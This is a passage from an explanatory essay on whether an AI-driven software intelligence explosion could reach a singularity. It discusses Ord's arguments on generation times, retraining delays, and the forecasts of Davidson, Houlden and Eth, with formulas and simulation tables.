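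Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. A new way of manufacturing chips takes decades, a better way of training models takes months, and a change to the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks) takes seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. An agent that kept rewriting its own scaffolding would probably soon stop improving if the model inside stayed the same.

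### What happens to r > 1

Once rounds cannot get shorter, growth depends on how much each round raises A. If each round raises A by the same percentage, growth is exponential, and if each adds the same amount, growth is linear. If the percentage keeps rising, the growth rate keeps rising too, but A is still finite on every date.

Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible and sketches how an explosion might unfold. Progress is exponential while people do the research. It accelerates as automation speeds up the rounds from human to machine pace, then becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and levels off as AI approaches some upper limit.

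*The Singularity Has a Distribution* proves that in the basic model, A stays finite for any value of r if new software reaches the automated workforce only after a fixed delay. In the long run, each delay period multiplies the exponent of A by r, so the threshold for lasting acceleration is still r > 1. At r = 1.2, for example, a gain of 10 orders of magnitude would become 12 after one more delay and about 14 after two. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds a similar limit for small departures from an existing trend. Above its threshold, these departures grow, but their growth rate levels off at a value inversely proportional to the delay, however fast research becomes.

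A moderate delay may make little difference if the acceleration is mild. In the earlier example, λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. With instant feedback, efficiency doubles 20 times in 5.6 years and becomes infinite after 7.5 years. If the company can replace its automated researchers only once every three months, the 20 doublings take about 6.6 years, and efficiency rises about 75-million-fold in 7.5 years.

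By that point, each three-month round quadruples efficiency, whereas the first round raised it by 36 percent. The acceleration continues only because, in the model, an ever larger workforce makes more progress in the same three months. If much of the work has to be done in sequence, or the company runs out of ways to divide it, the gain per round stops rising. With r above 1, growth would then accelerate for a while before settling into Ord's fast exponential.

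The speed of that exponential could matter more than whether the acceleration ever ends. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that software could improve by 11 orders of magnitude after full automation, or about 37 doublings. At one doubling per round, this improvement would take about three years with one-month rounds and about nine years with three-month rounds. If each three-month round brought a tenfold gain, it would take less than three years.

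### What measurements can show

Whether a singularity occurs depends on how f(A) behaves all the way to infinity, and researchers can measure only a finite part of it. Ord therefore argues that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Growth measured over one range could later become much faster or slow down.

Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. In the basic model, however, a rising growth rate always means a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite time.

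That curve rises about 1,300-fold in the first year and 3-trillion-fold in two years. Researchers who expect their model to fail before it reaches infinity would have the same concerns about this curve as about a hyperbola. For them, Ord's claim matters mainly as a warning against assuming that today's r will last. Davidson and Houlden's simulation has a falling r and an upper limit, so it does not depend on a singularity.

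Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. It would also help to know whether r has been rising or falling, and how far and how fast the generation time can shrink. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long first phase of training) and later reinforcement learning. Collecting these reports seems more useful than trying to establish whether a curve has a singularity. Even without a singularity, a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year, which Ord already considers dangerous.

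The choice of measure can mislead too. Suppose an AI system's failure rate falls steadily from 10 failures per 100 hours to none over ten months. The average time between failures is 10 hours at the start, 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine and infinite after ten. This curve is a hyperbola with a singularity, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. Ord warns that METR's time horizons are somewhat like this, so an infinite time horizon would not mean unlimited intelligence.

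### The time needed to retrain

Forecasters have studied training time more than any other delay. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Their main reason is that a company can use better software to shorten training. If training efficiency rises 30-fold, for example, the company could use a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable system.

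Eth and Davidson also point out that the length of a training run is partly a choice, in which companies weigh the benefit of finishing early against the cost of computing power and the prospect of cheaper chips later. During an explosion, a system could be out of date before a long run ended, so shorter runs would become more attractive. But they acknowledge that keeping r above 1 might be incompatible with making every run shorter than the last.

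Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates the size of the delay. Suppose software must double N times before the pace of software research doubles. In the basic model, N is 1/ε. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, which uses up one more doubling of training efficiency. The pace of the cycle therefore doubles after N + 1 software doublings instead of N.

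Progress still accelerates with retraining, because N + 1 is finite whenever N is. The delay is modest if the acceleration was going to be gradual. Davidson's median for N is 5, so retraining raises it to 6 and makes acceleration take about 20 percent longer. In an extreme case where N is 1, acceleration takes twice as long. In Chan and colleagues' example, ε is 0.39, so with retraining the pace would become infinite after about 26 months instead of 19.

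This calculation may overstate the delay because it treats research and training as separate steps, although researchers can keep working while a model trains. It could also badly understate the delay, because halving the number of operations halves the training time only if the chips can still do enough of them in parallel. The formula also sets no minimum length for a training run, so it leaves out the limit that Ord expects.

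Davidson's spreadsheet models give much longer delays. They assume that full automation arrives suddenly, when software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In the version with retraining, half the computing power goes to research and half to continual training. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite.

| N | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
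|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process take at least twice as long if the first training run takes 30 days, and about three times as long if it takes 100 days. The formula gives a smaller delay because it assumes that companies gradually shorten training as progress speeds up, so runs are already short when research becomes fully automated. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have become much shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining are large.

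These figures are only rough. Davidson writes that the effective computation behind the AI system grows 100-fold in the first 200 days, but the accompanying table implies 13-fold. Despite the title, the spreadsheet also assumes that new training is added to what the system has already learned, rather than that the system is retrained from scratch. Adding training is faster if it works. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil built a version that retrains from scratch each time, but gives no results from it.

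Davidson and Houlden later added the extra doubling to their simulation and found almost no effect.

| AI progress at the recent pace | With retraining | Without |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | 57% | 56% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 19% | 17% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 14% | 12% |

The chances are slightly higher with retraining, although one would expect them to be lower. Random variation between simulations may explain this, but the adjustment also makes slowdowns milder, because a company whose progress is slowing can let its training runs get longer again, and many of the simulated paths eventually slow down. The effect on acceleration is also small at the simulation's median values, where N is 20 rather than 5, so an extra doubling adds only 5 percent. Like the formula, this variant lets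 training runs shrink without limit, so its results are not evidence that a minimum length would be harmless.

### Improvements that skip retraining

A company can avoid much of the delay if it can improve its AI researchers without training new models. Eth and Davidson suggest better prompts and scaffolding, short rounds of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and new ways of modifying parts of a finished system. They also mention switching to an approach to AI that doesn't need long training. Methods that let a finished model run on less compute also take effect quickly, because the company can immediately run more copies.

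Such shortcuts could bring the singularity back, since the proof in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* does not cover systems with an additional channel of instant feedback. Suppose that a share u of each proportional gain in research labour arrives at once and the rest only after a fixed training delay. Research input is then

E = c A^u B^(1−u)

where B is the level that software efficiency had reached one delay earlier. Over a short enough period, B depends only on past progress, so A can reach infinity only if the instant part of the feedback is strong enough by itself. This requires uλ > β, or

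r > 1/u

If half of each gain arrives immediately, r must exceed 2 for A to reach infinity in finite time. With r between 1 and 2, progress still accelerates, but A remains finite at every date.

The share u would probably not stay constant. Prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning all work on an existing model. If Ord is right that such gains soon run out when the model does not change, more and more of the progress would have to wait for training.
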